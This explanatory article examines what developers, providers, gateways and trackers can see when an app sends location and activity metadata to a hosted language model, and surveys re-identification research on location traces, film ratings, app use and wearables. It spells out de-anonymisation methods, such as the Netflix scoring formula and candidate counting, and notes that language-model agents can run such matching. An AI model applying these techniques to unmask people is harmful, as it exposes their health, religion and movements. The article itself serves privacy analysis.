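# Privacy of behavioural and location metadata sent to hosted language models

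## What does an application send to a hosted model, and who can see it?

A hosted language model runs on another company's computers. An application sends it text over the internet, and the model sends back a reply. The company that runs the model and receives the request is the provider; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the largest. Large models need more computing power than a phone has. *LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025), a study of Android apps, reports that developers typically put these models on a server or reach them through one.

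Many applications send a hosted model more than a question. Sleep trackers, fitness apps and calendars hold metadata, which is data about a person's activity (places, times, durations, app categories, counts) rather than the words or images the person produced. Developers have a reason to send this metadata because a model can turn it into advice. Those who worry about privacy often delete names, email addresses and phone numbers first and leave the rest unchanged, but what remains is not necessarily anonymous. This practice is identifier stripping, which the industry mostly calls PII (personally identifiable information) removal. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) observe in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that the most widely adopted privacy tools for prompts tend to work in roughly this way, by removing or masking parts of the text.

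### The weekly digest

In an invented example, a nurse works nights in a city of 400,000 people, and an app on her phone asks a hosted model why she is tired. With the question, the app sends a record of her past seven days, called the weekly digest. The digest lists five places, with the latitude and longitude of each rounded to 0.01 degree, its category (home, work, gym, clinic or place of worship), and the hours at which she arrived and left. It also includes the times she slept, the hours she spent in each category of app, and a random user number that stays the same from week to week. The app has removed her name, email address, phone number and device identifier.

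A hundredth of a degree is about 1.1 km from north to south. The east-west distance is shorter because the meridians converge towards the poles, and is about 0.7 km at 50 degrees of latitude. Each place in the digest is therefore an area of the city rather than an address. A developer could call this record anonymous in good faith.

### What travels with the question

The app writes the digest into the prompt as text, either as a bare list or in sentences. *What You Prompt Is What You Get* (Caut, Zenebe and colleagues, 2026) describes an application that turns each of a person's personality test scores into phrases such as "The candidate tends to be more social", then passes the resulting paragraph to a model with the instruction to act as a recruiter. The nurse's app might write that she was at work from 20:00 on Tuesday to 08:00 on Wednesday and slept from 10:00 to 15:00. Anyone who can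 read the prompt can see these places and times, however they are worded.

A request also has fields outside the prompt. The sample in OpenAI's *Safety best practices* runs to a few lines: an API key, the name of the model, the message, a limit on the length of the reply, and a code for the user. The API key is a secret string by which the provider knows which account to bill. That account belongs to the developer, and the nurse does not appear in it. (Someone who feeds their own location history to a model with their own key is in a different position, since the name and the payment card on the account are then theirs.)

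The user code is for policing abuse. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that developers send a "safety identifier", a string unique to each user, and describes it as a "stable way to trace activity back to an individual end user". It asks developers to hash the username or email address first, which turns the same input into the same scrambled string every time. Anthropic has a similar optional field and asks developers to keep names, email addresses and phone numbers out of it. The nurse's random number would be acceptable in either company's field.

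If the developer turns on web search, the request can also include a location hint. OpenAI accepts a country, region, city and time zone, and supplies no location to the search if the developer omits the hint. The hint would add little to the digest's request, because the coordinates already identify the city.

Every message carries the internet (IP) address of the machine that sent it. If the phone calls the provider directly, the provider sees the phone's address. If the request goes through the developer's server, the developer sees the phone's address and the provider sees the server's. Either way, the provider can tell roughly when the phone sent the request. An app that sends its request whenever the nurse first picks up her phone therefore reveals when she woke, even if somebody has deleted the sleep times from the digest.

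Some of the content may also go beyond the model's host. With OpenAI's web search tool, the model uses the content of the prompt to decide whether to search. The tool has live internet access by default, but a developer can restrict it to stored pages. A model that reads the digest could plausibly search for sleep clinics in the nurse's city, and whoever handles that search would then have the city and the complaint, but not the digest. Developers can also connect outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to call another company's software. OpenAI treats MCP servers as third parties, and data sent to them is subject to those companies' own retention policies.

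The reply comes back along the same route. It should be handled as carefully as the request, since it may state something the digest only implied, for example that the nurse's sleep pattern looks like a disorder.

### Who can read it

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish four parties to a request: the app on the phone, the developer's server, the provider's server, and a server hosting databases or services the app uses. In the simplest arrangement, the phone calls the provider directly. In others, the request passes through the developer's server. Each machine along the way can read the request, filter it, check it against limits or add instructions to it.

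Encryption in transit does not stop the developer or the provider from reading the digest. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) found that the health apps in its traffic analysis sent their data over HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between an app and a server. HTTPS prevents the operator of a mobile network or a café's wi-fi from reading the digest, but the operator can still see which server the phone contacts, when, and how much data passes, and those patterns can be revealing. The developer's server decrypts the request, then encrypts it again to send it to the provider. It is decrypted again on the provider's side because an ordinary hosted model computes on readable text. This last decryption may happen on another company's machines. For requests to its American and European regional addresses, OpenAI uses a service from Cloudflare, a network company,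 so that decryption takes place inside the chosen region.

The health-app study also found that the apps connected to many third-party services, most of them trackers that profile users for advertising. Changing the prompt would not fix this, because a tracker runs inside the app and can collect data before the app removes any of it from the prompt.

Developers may reach a provider's models through another company. Gateways such as OpenRouter and Vercel sell developers one connection to many providers' models. When a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter uses the developer's code for that user to create a hashed identity and never forwards the original code. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a field that lets developers show OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta which requests come from the same end user without naming that user. In both cases, the provider can still distinguish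 between users. A cloud company can also offer a provider's models at its own address, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's, in which case the cloud company receives the request.

The table lists what each party can technically read when the nurse's app sends the digest. Contracts may limit what a party is allowed to do with it.

| Party | Can read | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| App developer | Everything that passes through its server, her account, her phone's network address | The prompt, if the phone calls the provider directly and the app keeps no copy |
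| Mobile network or wi-fi operator | The server contacted, the time, the amount of data | The prompt and the reply |
| Gateway | Prompt, reply, user number, the developer's account with the gateway | Her name; her phone's network address, if the developer's server makes the call |
| Provider, or a cloud host that offers its model | Prompt, reply, user code, the developer's account, the time | Her name; her phone's network address, if a server makes the call |
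| Subcontractor that decrypts traffic | The request and the reply as they pass | The developer's account records |
| Tool or MCP operator | Whatever the model or the app passes on | The rest of the prompt |

Ganesh and colleagues simplify this picture by separating a trusted local environment from the communication channel and the model, where they assume an adversary may be present. The trusted environment can extend beyond the phone. If a bank gives its customers access to a model, it includes the bank's own machines. The position of this boundary affects what the developer can see about the nurse. If the app strips the digest on her phone, the developer doesn't need to hold her movements next to her name. If the developer's server strips it, the provider receives the same digest, but the developer has seen the full version.

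### When is a record anonymous?

A direct identifier is a value that names or reaches one person by itself, such as a name, an email address or a phone number. The nurse's app has removed those. Most of what remains consists of quasi-identifiers, values that identify nobody alone but do so in combination. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of the EU's privacy regulators, illustrates the idea with a street camera. In the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), many people on the street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both, and so the two facts together pick that person out. The nurse's home area and her working hours could combine in the same way. (The guidelines are a draft; according to Inside Privacy (2026), the public consultation was to run until 30 October 2026.)

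The random user number is hard to classify. Developers who strip identifiers usually leave it in, because it doesn't include the nurse's name or a way to contact them. However, the EDPB lists reference codes alongside names as direct identifiers, and gives the IP address as another example of a single value that can identify someone because it is unique within its context. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* calls a code like "USER12345" an indirect identifier.

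The digest is at best pseudonymised data as long as someone can look the number up. Data are pseudonymised when their direct identifiers have been removed or replaced with a code, but further information can still tie them to a person. Here that information might be a table in which the developer matches user numbers to email addresses. Data are anonymous when nobody can tie them to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. According to the EDPB's *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* page, pseudonymisation aims to weaken the link to a person, while anonymisation aims to sever it. The draft guidelines require the likelihood of identification to be insignificant rather than zero, and they allow the same data to be anonymous for one holder but not for another.

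A code can also weaken privacy by making records easier to link. European Law Blog's *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation* points out that pseudonymisation may do this even while it protects confidentiality. The user number lets the provider combine ten weekly digests into one ten-week record without having to work out which ones belong together.

### Singling out, linking and inferring

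"Identifying" someone covers several different harms, not just finding out their name. The EDPB's draft tests data against three criteria, which McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* traces to a 2014 opinion by European regulators.

Singling out means telling one person apart from everybody else. The EDPB now words its criterion as "no record isolation": the data must contain no unique combination of values that relates to a single individual. A digest held on its own always fails this test because there is nothing else for it to match, so the test is more informative when a provider holds digests from thousands of the app's users and checks whether any two look alike. Singling someone out doesn't require their name. The EDPB says that identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. Its example is an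 advertising company that recognises visitors across websites by a pseudonym derived from their devices and chooses their adverts accordingly. Model providers do something comparable. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its policies, it can block that user's safety identifier from its models, and it says that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. The nurse could therefore lose access to the model even if nobody at OpenAI knew who she was.

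Being a number on a blocked list is much less serious than having an employer read about one's visits to a clinic. This is a reason to distinguish singling out from re-identification, which means linking a record without direct identifiers to a specific named person. Still, a record that stands out from all the others is far easier to match with a name.

According to William Fry, data meet the EDPB's criterion on linking if nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record of the same individual in a different dataset. For the digest, that other dataset could be the developer's list of accounts or the gym's log of who came in and when. The link does harm when the other dataset contains something the digest lacks, especially a name.

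Inferring means working out a fact that the record does not state. The EDPB counts an inference against the data only if it is specific, meaning it concerns one identifiable individual, and meaningful. A meaningful inference is roughly one that could affect that individual's rights and interests and comes from the data rather than from general knowledge, such as the fact that night work makes people tired. The digest would support the inference that this user worships at a mosque, which is not general knowledge, if the square it marks as a place of worship contained one mosque and no other place of worship.

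One of the EDPB's examples resembles the nurse's digest. A company receives precise location data from a mobile app, removes all direct identifiers and sorts the rest into 24-hour tracks. One user is in the same residential building every weekday from 20:00 to 08:00 and in the same commercial building from 09:00 to 17:00. The EDPB concludes that someone could infer the user's home and work addresses from these tracks. The nurse's digest hides her exact location better, because it uses squares about a kilometre across instead of buildings. But it is more revealing in another way, because the app has already labelled her home, the clinic and the place of worship, while the company in the example has to deduce which building is the home.

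An application might send a hosted model a digest containing only five squares on a map of a user's city and the hours she keeps. Could anyone who holds the digest link it to her? And what obligations does the provider have to her, if it has to read the whole digest to answer her question but its agreement is with the app's developer?

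## How few places and times are enough to single a person out?

Someone can link the weekly digest to the nurse only if it differs from other people's records. Researchers study this with traces, each of which is the sequence of places, times or actions that a device or service records for one person. Each entry is a point, such as "in this square between 20:00 and 21:00 on Tuesday". The usual measure is uniqueness, which many papers call unicity. It is the share of people who can be matched to exactly one trace using a given number of known points.

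To calculate it, a researcher picks a person from a dataset, draws p points at random from that person's trace, and counts the traces that contain all p of them. The count is never below one, because the person's own trace always matches. If it is exactly one, those points single the person out. Pyrgelis, Kourtellis and colleagues (2018), in *There goes Wally*, express this as a count over the whole dataset D, where L is the set of points drawn:

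ν(L, D) = the number of traces in D that contain every point in L

Uniqueness at p points is the share of draws in which only one person matches all p points (ν = 1). One point is rarely enough, since hundreds of people may be in the hospital's square on a Tuesday evening. Each further point rules out everyone who doesn't match it as well, so the number of matching people drops quickly.

### Four points

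The best-known result comes from *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013). The study used fifteen months of mobile phone data for 1.5 million people, with each person's location recorded by the hour and as precisely as the spacing of the carrier's antennas allowed. Four points, each a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of the people.

They then made the data coarser in space and in time, and derived a formula for uniqueness from the resolution of the data and the amount of outside information. By that formula, uniqueness falls roughly as the 1/10 power of the resolution. If r is the factor by which somebody coarsens the data, the rule is approximately

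uniqueness after blurring ≈ uniqueness before × r^(−1/10)

Data ten times coarser would keep 79% of their uniqueness, so a starting value of 95% would fall to about 75%. With data a hundred times coarser, it would fall to about 60%. Halving uniqueness would take data 1,024 times coarser, equivalent to recording someone's location in six-week blocks instead of hourly. The fitted rule behind these estimates may well break down before that point. Still, someone who rounds a place to the nearest kilometre instead of the nearest hundred metres should expect to gain little privacy.

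The exponent can differ between datasets, though. Pyrgelis and colleagues studied one day of network records from more than 30 million subscribers of a mobile operator, and found that three or four points were enough to single out one trace among tens of millions. In their data, making the times 12 times coarser or the places 25 times coarser cut the probability of a unique match by up to a factor of four. Under the 1/10 rule, the factor would be about 1.3 or 1.4. The two studies differ in the length of the traces, the number of people and the starting resolution, so neither figure applies directly to an app's weekly digest.

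Some people are also easier to single out than others. Pyrgelis and colleagues found that points in less popular places made matching easier, and that people who moved around a lot were more exposed. *The Third-Party Access Effect* (2026), a study of student activity logs, warns more generally that uniqueness is an average over everyone in the dataset, which hides the people at higher risk. The nurse is probably one of them, because she is at work at three in the morning, when most of the city is at home.

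### Does a larger crowd help?

A dataset of one and a half million people is small compared with the population of a country, and critics argued that a much smaller share of people would be unique in a larger one. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested this in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, using three months of call records from a million people. The records had a resolution of about one square kilometre and one hour, close to that of the digest.

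As random samples from the million people grew from 100,000 to the full set, the share singled out by three known points fell from 98% to 93%. In the full set, two points singled out 69% of people and four points 98%.

A simulation extends the analysis beyond a million people. Each simulated person has ten neighbouring antennas, a number of records, and times and places that follow the patterns in the real data. Based on this simulation, four points would single out an estimated 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million.

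A simulation can be wrong, so they also calculated a lower bound on uniqueness. Uniqueness falls as people join the dataset, but each newcomer lowers it by less than the one before. Continuing the curve's slope at one million people in a straight line must therefore give values below the curve for larger populations. At 60 million people, that line has fallen to 22% with four points and to 87% with five. The proof assumes that people's traces are independent, which ignores couples who travel together, though this should matter little in a dataset of millions.

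The gap between 22% and 93% is wide, and the result depends heavily on the number of points. Farzanehfar and colleagues ran 63 versions of their simulation with a population of 20 million, varying their assumptions about how active people are and how often they visit each place. Four points singled out 88% of people on average and 43% in the lowest version. Two points singled out 31% on average, with a range of 7% to 70%. Even the 22% floor is far above the 5% risk of re-identification that the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

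A large provider might receive digests from millions of people through many apps. On this evidence, being one of those millions would do little to hide the nurse, because a week of places and hours contains many more than five points.

### Home and work

These experiments draw points at random, but people who know the nurse are more likely to know her anchor places, the places she returns to regularly, above all home and work. In *Anonymization Of Location Data Does Not Work*, Zang and Bolot (2011) used more than 30 billion call records from 25 million phone users across the United States to find each user's most visited locations, then compared them with public information such as census data. The top two are probably home and work. According to *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, somebody who had users' home and work addresses could identify up to 35% of them from their two most visited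 phone towers.

Golle and Partridge (2009), in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, examined how the size of the area affects whether home and workplace single a person out. They used 2004 US Census Bureau data on the homes and workplaces of 103 million workers in 42 states. The records were synthetic, but the Bureau had built them to preserve the real pattern of who lives where and works where. For each worker, Golle and Partridge counted the people with the same home and work areas, including the worker. This group is the worker's anonymity set, and a set of one means the pair is unique.

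| Size of area | Half of workers are in a set of at most | A tenth are in a set of at most | A twentieth are in a set of at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census block (a city block, in towns) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Census tract (about 1,600 resident workers) | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| County | 34,980 | 446 | 92 |

Golle and Partridge equate the tract with location data blurred by about a kilometre, so the middle row applies to the digest. At that level, 24% of workers shared their pair of home and work tracts with at most four other people. These sets don't reflect when anyone works. They are also smaller for people who live in one tract and work in another, as 94% of the workers did.

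### Counting the nurse's candidates

The same kind of count can be made for the digest with invented numbers. Suppose that 3,000 people live in the nurse's home square, that 2% of them work in the square containing her hospital, and that 1 in 20 of those work nights. Then

3,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 3

Just two of the nurse's five places narrow the candidates to three people, the nurse and two others. Her gym is a third place. If one person in ten goes to a gym in that square, each of the other two has a 90% chance of being ruled out. The chance that both are ruled out, leaving only the nurse, is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

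The multiplication is exact only if each share describes the people still left at that step. Someone trying to match the digest would rarely have such figures. They might know that 1 in 20 workers across the city works nights, and apply that share to the people who work in the hospital's square. This assumes independence, meaning that where people work has no bearing on when they work, which is clearly false for a hospital. If a quarter of the people who work in that square work nights, 15 residents of the nurse's home square fit instead of three. The gym may also narrow the group less than expected. If it is next to the hospital and half the night staff use it, adding it leaves about eight candidates, whereas the citywide share of one in ten would leave one or two.

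Dependence can also make the true count lower than three. If no buses run at night from her part of the city, few night workers will live there.

Real data suggest that ignoring the links between a person's places usually makes people look more unique than they are. When Farzanehfar and colleagues replaced each person's places with antennas from anywhere in the country, their simulation overestimated uniqueness, because a real person's places lie close together and neighbours use them too. Golle and Partridge found larger anonymity sets among people who live and work in the same area than among those who work elsewhere. A nurse who lives beside her hospital would be harder to pick out than one who commutes across the city.

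The digest also shows which nights she worked, a detail that separates people on the same ward. Three nights out of seven can fall in 35 combinations. If the rota used them all equally, a colleague would have a 1 in 35 chance of working the same three nights. But rotas often keep the same team together, so this figure too depends on an assumption of independence that may not hold.

### Unique among whom?

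The measured percentages each describe the people in one dataset, and most datasets leave out most of the population. This led to a long dispute after de Montjoye and other colleagues published a second study in 2015, which reported that four purchases were enough to re-identify most of the 1.1 million customers in a set of credit card records.

Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2018), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, made two objections. First, a record that is unique in a sample may be identical to that of someone outside the sample, so a match doesn't prove that it is the right person. Second, even if a record is unique in the whole population, someone still has to link it to a source that contains names, such as an electoral roll. In a letter to *Science*, Barth-Jones, El Emam and colleagues (2015) likewise asked that claims about re-identification reflect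 how likely an attack is, as well as whether it is possible.

The first objection can matter a great deal. Khaled El Emam, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, simulated a population of 22 million cardholders and took a 5% sample. He found that 90% of the sample could be unique when less than 1% of the population was. For example, if each person's data matched that of exactly two others, nobody in the population would be unique. But a 5% sample would miss each match 95% of the time and both about 90% of the time, so about 90% of the people in the sample would look unique.

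In the version of the calculation that leaves three candidates, the nurse also has two doubles. Suppose that one person in twenty in her city uses the app. There is then a 90% chance that neither double uses it, in which case the provider holds only one digest that fits. An employer who found that digest but didn't know which of the three used the app would have a one in three chance of naming the right person.

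A colleague who has seen the app on the nurse's phone is in a much stronger position. She knows that the provider holds the nurse's digest, so she can rule out people who don't use the app. If only one digest fits, it is the nurse's. If she had to guess among all the digests that fit, she would still be right about 95% of the time. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague argue in *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) that the statistical objections are true but less comforting than they sound, because uniqueness in the sample is enough for an attacker who knows the person is in it. They add that an attacker may not need to be certain. An employer who only suspects that a digest belongs to the nurse could treat her differently.

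El Emam's figure also depends on how doubles are distributed, and Farzanehfar and colleagues checked his method against real traces. As they describe it, the method assumes that each person is either unique or has exactly one double, and they prove that this always gives the lowest possible estimate. Two points singled out 86% of people in a sample of 200,000 from their million. The method would explain this by supposing that 30% of the million are unique and that the sample happens to miss the double of four in five of the rest, since 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.86. The true figure for the million was about 70%. Sánchez and colleagues' own data point the same way. They used a synthetic version of the records of nearly four million Californian hospital patients, which covered every patient in the state for a year and so left no room for doubles outside the dataset. Somebody who knew all of a patient's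 listed features could still pick out 75% of them. (Their answer was to group similar records until none stood alone, which is a form of deliberate blurring.)

### Estimating whether a match is right

An attacker can also estimate the chance that a match is correct without seeing the whole population. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, showed how to do this for tables of personal attributes such as age, gender and postcode. They fit a statistical model to the sample, which learns how common each value is and how the values go together, so it doesn't assume independence. From the model they estimate q, the probability that a randomly chosen person has the same values as the record in question. In a population of n people,

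chance that the record is unique = (1 − q)^(n − 1)

chance that a match is correct = (1 − (1 − q)^n) / (nq)

The second number is higher than the first because a match can be correct even when other people also fit. If three people fit equally well, choosing one at random is right one time in three.

They applied this to a 1997 case in which the researcher Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, from his postcode, date of birth and gender. They estimated that Weld had a 58% chance of being unique on those three facts and that Sweeney's match had a 77% chance of being correct. If the records had also included his number of children, the match would have had a 99.8% chance of being correct. Across all their test data, when the model gave a record more than a 95% chance of being unique, it was wrong about 7% of the time. This seriously weakens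 the argument that a partial dataset always leaves room for doubt. However, they tested attributes that stay fixed from one record to the next, unlike a week of movements.

A later paper by Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (2025), also covers traces. It models how correctness, the share of people whom a technique identifies correctly, falls as the crowd grows. In the simplest case, each person scores one divided by the number of people with the same known facts, and correctness is the average score. One of the formula's two parameters measures how much information the known facts carry, and the other measures how unevenly people are spread over common and rare combinations of facts. A researcher can fit both to results from a small experiment and then forecast the results of a larger one. In the paper's example, a technique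 that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 would be right about 21% of the time among 10,000.

So the critics are right that impressive results from a small test can mean very little. But techniques differ greatly in how fast their accuracy falls as the population grows. Rocher and colleagues forecast that identifying authors by their writing style would fail quickly beyond about 1,000 candidates, whereas one face recognition system would still be right for 62% of the world's population. They report that location traces have remained identifying in large populations, while smartphone app usage has not. The five squares in the nurse's digest are therefore likely to do more to single her out than the hours she spent in each category of app.

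A low forecast doesn't guarantee safety either. Rocher and colleagues point out that some people are still identifiable at a correctness of 5%, and that other techniques can find the records that stand out most. But a high forecast under reasonable assumptions is good evidence of a risk.

The objection about samples is thus strongest when an attacker knows only two or three facts about a person and doesn't know whether that person is in the data. It is much weaker when the attacker knows a week of places and hours, or is a colleague who knows that the nurse uses the app. The experiments do make the attacker's task easier in one respect, because the known points come from the same trace the attacker is trying to find. A colleague's memory of when the nurse was at the gym may be off by an hour or a day, and an exact search would then miss her.

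The second objection, that a unique record still has no name on it, still holds. The provider may have the only digest in the city with this home square, this hospital and these nights, but no list of people to compare it with. The hospital's payroll office does have such a list, with every nurse's home address and shifts.

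## What do activity records reveal when names and coordinates are left out?

The developer could next delete the coordinates too. The nurse's digest would then list her five places only by category, but would otherwise be unchanged. The payroll office could no longer look up her home square, but it could still compare her working hours with its rota.

This record describes the nurse's routine, even though it has no coordinates to plot on a map. Someone might recognise her by her habits, or learn about her health or religion without finding out who she is.

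### Why rare habits single people out

Records of behaviour are usually sparse, meaning each contains only a tiny part of what a person could have done. Even the keenest customer of a large online shop buys very few of its products. Popular items appear in so many records that they barely help tell customers apart, but most records also contain a few unusual items, which differ from person to person.

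*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a person's film ratings can be distinctive even without a name attached. Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed the subscribers' names but kept the films, ratings and dates. Nine in ten subscribers had rated at least five films outside the 500 most rated. For most subscribers, the films they had in common with any other subscriber made up no more than half of all the films the two had rated.

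The attack starts with a few facts about somebody, such as the films a colleague has mentioned at work, roughly when she saw them and how much she liked them. It has four steps:

1. Look for each known film in every record, and give the record points if the film is there. The closer the rating and date are to the known ones, the more points it gets.
2. Multiply the points for each film by a weight that is larger for rarer films.
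3. Add up the points for each record.
4. Accept the record with the highest score only if it is well ahead of the second. Otherwise, report that there is no match.

If n is the number of subscribers who rated a film, g the gap between the two ratings in stars and t the gap between the two dates in days, the score is

score = sum over the known films of (1 / log n) × (e^(−g/1.5) + e^(−t/30))

A film with 100 ratings therefore counts two and a half times as much as a film with 100,000. A mistake lowers the score without ruling the record out, so a colleague who misremembers a date could still find a record that an exact search would miss. If the attacker is off by one star on the rating and two weeks on the date, the film still earns 57% of its points.

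The fourth step guards against false matches, which were a serious risk because Netflix had published the records of only about one subscriber in eight. Narayanan and Shmatikov accepted a match only if the best score exceeded the second-best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores. When they tested this rule by deleting the target's record and searching again, with high probability the search correctly reported no match.

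An attacker with eight films, two of them completely wrong, and dates off by up to 14 days could single out 99% of records. Two films were enough for 68% if the dates were right to within three days. Without dates, an attacker who had six films right out of eight, all from outside the top 500, could still single out 84%.

They also proved that a bigger crowd gives little protection. Suppose that a stranger's record agrees with a randomly chosen fact about the target at most half the time. In a dataset of N people, the expected number of strangers who fit all of m facts is then at most

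N / 2^m

Suppose each fact an attacker knows about a person is true of half the people in a dataset, independently of the other facts. Among 500,000 people, the attacker needs 26 facts to bring the chance that someone else matches all of them below 0.01. Among 50 million people, a hundred times as many, the attacker needs only seven more. This is a worst case for the attacker. The Netflix attack needed far fewer facts because a rare film rules out nearly everybody at once.

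To attach names, Narayanan and Shmatikov turned to IMDb, a public website where people rate films, often under their real names. They checked a few dozen IMDb users and found what appeared to be the Netflix records of two. The scores of those records were 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up. They had no list of true answers to confirm the matches, and the sample was too small to show how many subscribers somebody could name in this way. (Language-model agents can now do the matching from plain instructions, as Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found when they repeated this attack and a similar one on search histories from AOL.)

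A single link between an activity record and a name can do lasting damage to someone's privacy. Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that once a subscriber's film history is public under her name, she can't safely discuss those films from a new anonymous account, because anyone could trace the account back to her.

### Apps, websites and contacts

Phone use is sparse too. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* (Sekara, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2021) covered 3.5 million people in 33 countries over 12 months. The data showed only whether a person had used an app in a given month, and excluded apps made by the phone's manufacturer. On average, people used 76 apps over the year. Four apps picked at random from a person's list were enough to single out 21.8% of people, and the four least popular apps on the list were enough for 91.2%. Sekara and colleagues regard both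 attacks as unrealistic, and treat the first figure as a baseline and the second as an upper bound.

In samples of 20,000 people from each country, knowing five random apps a person used was enough to single out 66.5% of Americans but only 41.2% of Finns. People were easier to single out in summer, when travel and sport changed which apps they used.

Sekara, Mones and Jonsson (2018) tested whether people are harder to identify in a larger population in *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior*, an earlier version of the study. As the sample grew from 1 million to 3.5 million people, the share singled out by five random apps fell from 46% to 32%. With the five rarest apps, it fell only from 97% to 93%. Rocher and colleagues' forecast that app use identifies people poorly in large populations therefore applies better to an attacker who knows a random few of someone's apps than to one who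 knows the rarest ones.

The nurse's digest gives hours per category instead of a list of apps. Nearly everyone uses messaging and social media, so her totals lack the rare items that make a list of apps distinctive. Exact totals could still identify her to a company that already holds the same log. If an advertising tracker on her phone recorded 3 hours 12 minutes of messaging and 47 minutes of games that week, the company behind it could match the two records by those numbers alone. Rounding the totals would make this harder.

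A list of websites can be unique to one person even if none of the sites is obscure. Oliveira, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, followed 2,148 people in Germany for a month. For 95% of them, nobody else in the sample had the same four most visited sites. The sample was small, and uniqueness fell as the number of people grew, but in their tests adding a fifth site made up for the loss.

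A person whose records are unique in one period can still be hard to recognise in the next. Bird, Segall and Lopatka (2020), in *Replication*, collected two weeks of browsing from about 52,000 Firefox users and found that 99% of the distinct profiles were unique. They could re-identify only about half of the users who had visited at least 50 sites, but more than 80% of those who had visited 150 or more. Oliveira and colleagues tested stability only over hours.

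Contact patterns can identify people over long periods. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) used 35 weeks of call and text records from 43,606 subscribers of a mobile carrier. They model an attacker who has one week of a known person's records and searches for that person in records from an earlier period, in which everyone has a different pseudonym. The two sets have no records in common, so the attacker can't match individual calls or texts.

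A neural network condenses each week of a person's records into a list of numbers, or profile, using features such as the number of calls, the time between them and how evenly they are spread over the person's contacts. It is trained to place the profiles of two weeks from the same person closer together than those of two different people. The attacker then picks the person whose profile is nearest to the target's. A random guess would be right about 0.002% of the time.

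| Records the attacker has | Right person ranked first after 1 week | Right person in top ten after 1 week | Right person ranked first after 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own calls and texts | 14.7% | 34.7% | 5.8% |
| The target's and those of the target's contacts | 52.4% | 77.2% | 24.3% |

Accuracy dipped in weeks with a national holiday, which suggests that the network was recognising people's weekly routines. These results cast doubt on whether the developer could separate the nurse's weeks by giving her a new user number every Monday. It is hard to judge how far the results apply to the digest, because it contains no contacts and Creţu and colleagues did not test places or sleep.

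### Movement and typing

An app that sends raw sensor readings reveals more than one that sends totals. Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar (2026), in *Sharing digital health data responsibly*, warn that raw motion signals from a wearable device can work as a biometric identifier. They cite the WristPrint study, which re-identified people with 96% accuracy from one day of data.

A large test on everyday movement gave more mixed results. Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025), in *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, used wrist readings taken 80 times a second in a US health survey. They extracted three minutes of walking per person, trained a model on most of it and tried to recognise the person from the rest. With 13,367 people, and training and test data from the same mix of days, one model placed the right person in the top 1% of its guesses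 96% of the time, though that 1% is still about 134 people.

When the test data came from a later day, the best model's first guess was right for only 5.2% of 10,770 people, which is still about 560 times better than chance. More walking data improved accuracy. With 30 minutes from each of 1,541 people, the first guess was right 27% of the time, even on a later day. A high accuracy figure for wearable data therefore means little unless we know how many people were in the test and whether the two recordings came from different days.

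Typing rhythm appears to be weaker evidence. Software can measure how long someone holds down each key and the time between keys, but *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2025) lists low accuracy and low permanence as disadvantages, since people's typing changes over time. The nurse's question reaches the provider as finished text, without these timings, unless the app also records and sends them.

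### What a stranger can infer

The digest labels one of the nurse's places as a clinic, so anyone who reads it can tell that she went to one, even without knowing her name. Other conclusions require a short inference, which can be wrong, as these invented patterns show.

| Pattern in the digests | Likely inference | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic at the same hour every week | A course of treatment | Driving a relative to appointments |
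| A place of worship every Friday at midday | The user is Muslim | Volunteering at a food bank |
| Work from 20:00 to 08:00 | Shift work, perhaps in a hospital, a factory or security | A temporary project with a team abroad |
| No place and no sleep times every Saturday night | A partner who lives elsewhere | A phone switched off at weekends |
| Fewer hours at work, more in job-search apps | A loss of income | A planned change of career |

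Replacing the labels with "place A" to "place E" would not fully hide them, because a reader could infer some of them from the hours. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, built a system that treats a location where someone spends nights and weekends as a likely home, and one where they spend weekdays as a likely workplace. This rule works for most people, but in a week with four or more night shifts, the system could mistake the nurse's hospital for her home.

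App use and contact records can also reveal personal traits. Sekara and colleagues cite research that predicted age, ethnicity, income, religion and relationship status from the apps people use. Creţu and colleagues cite studies that used contact records to predict people's wealth, personality, tendency to overspend and who their partner is. *Uncovering Social States in Healthy and Clinical Populations Using Digital Phenotyping* is based on 42 days of logs showing when participants started and stopped using each app. The researchers grouped the apps by type and stored no message content. The app hours in the digest are a condensed version of such a log.

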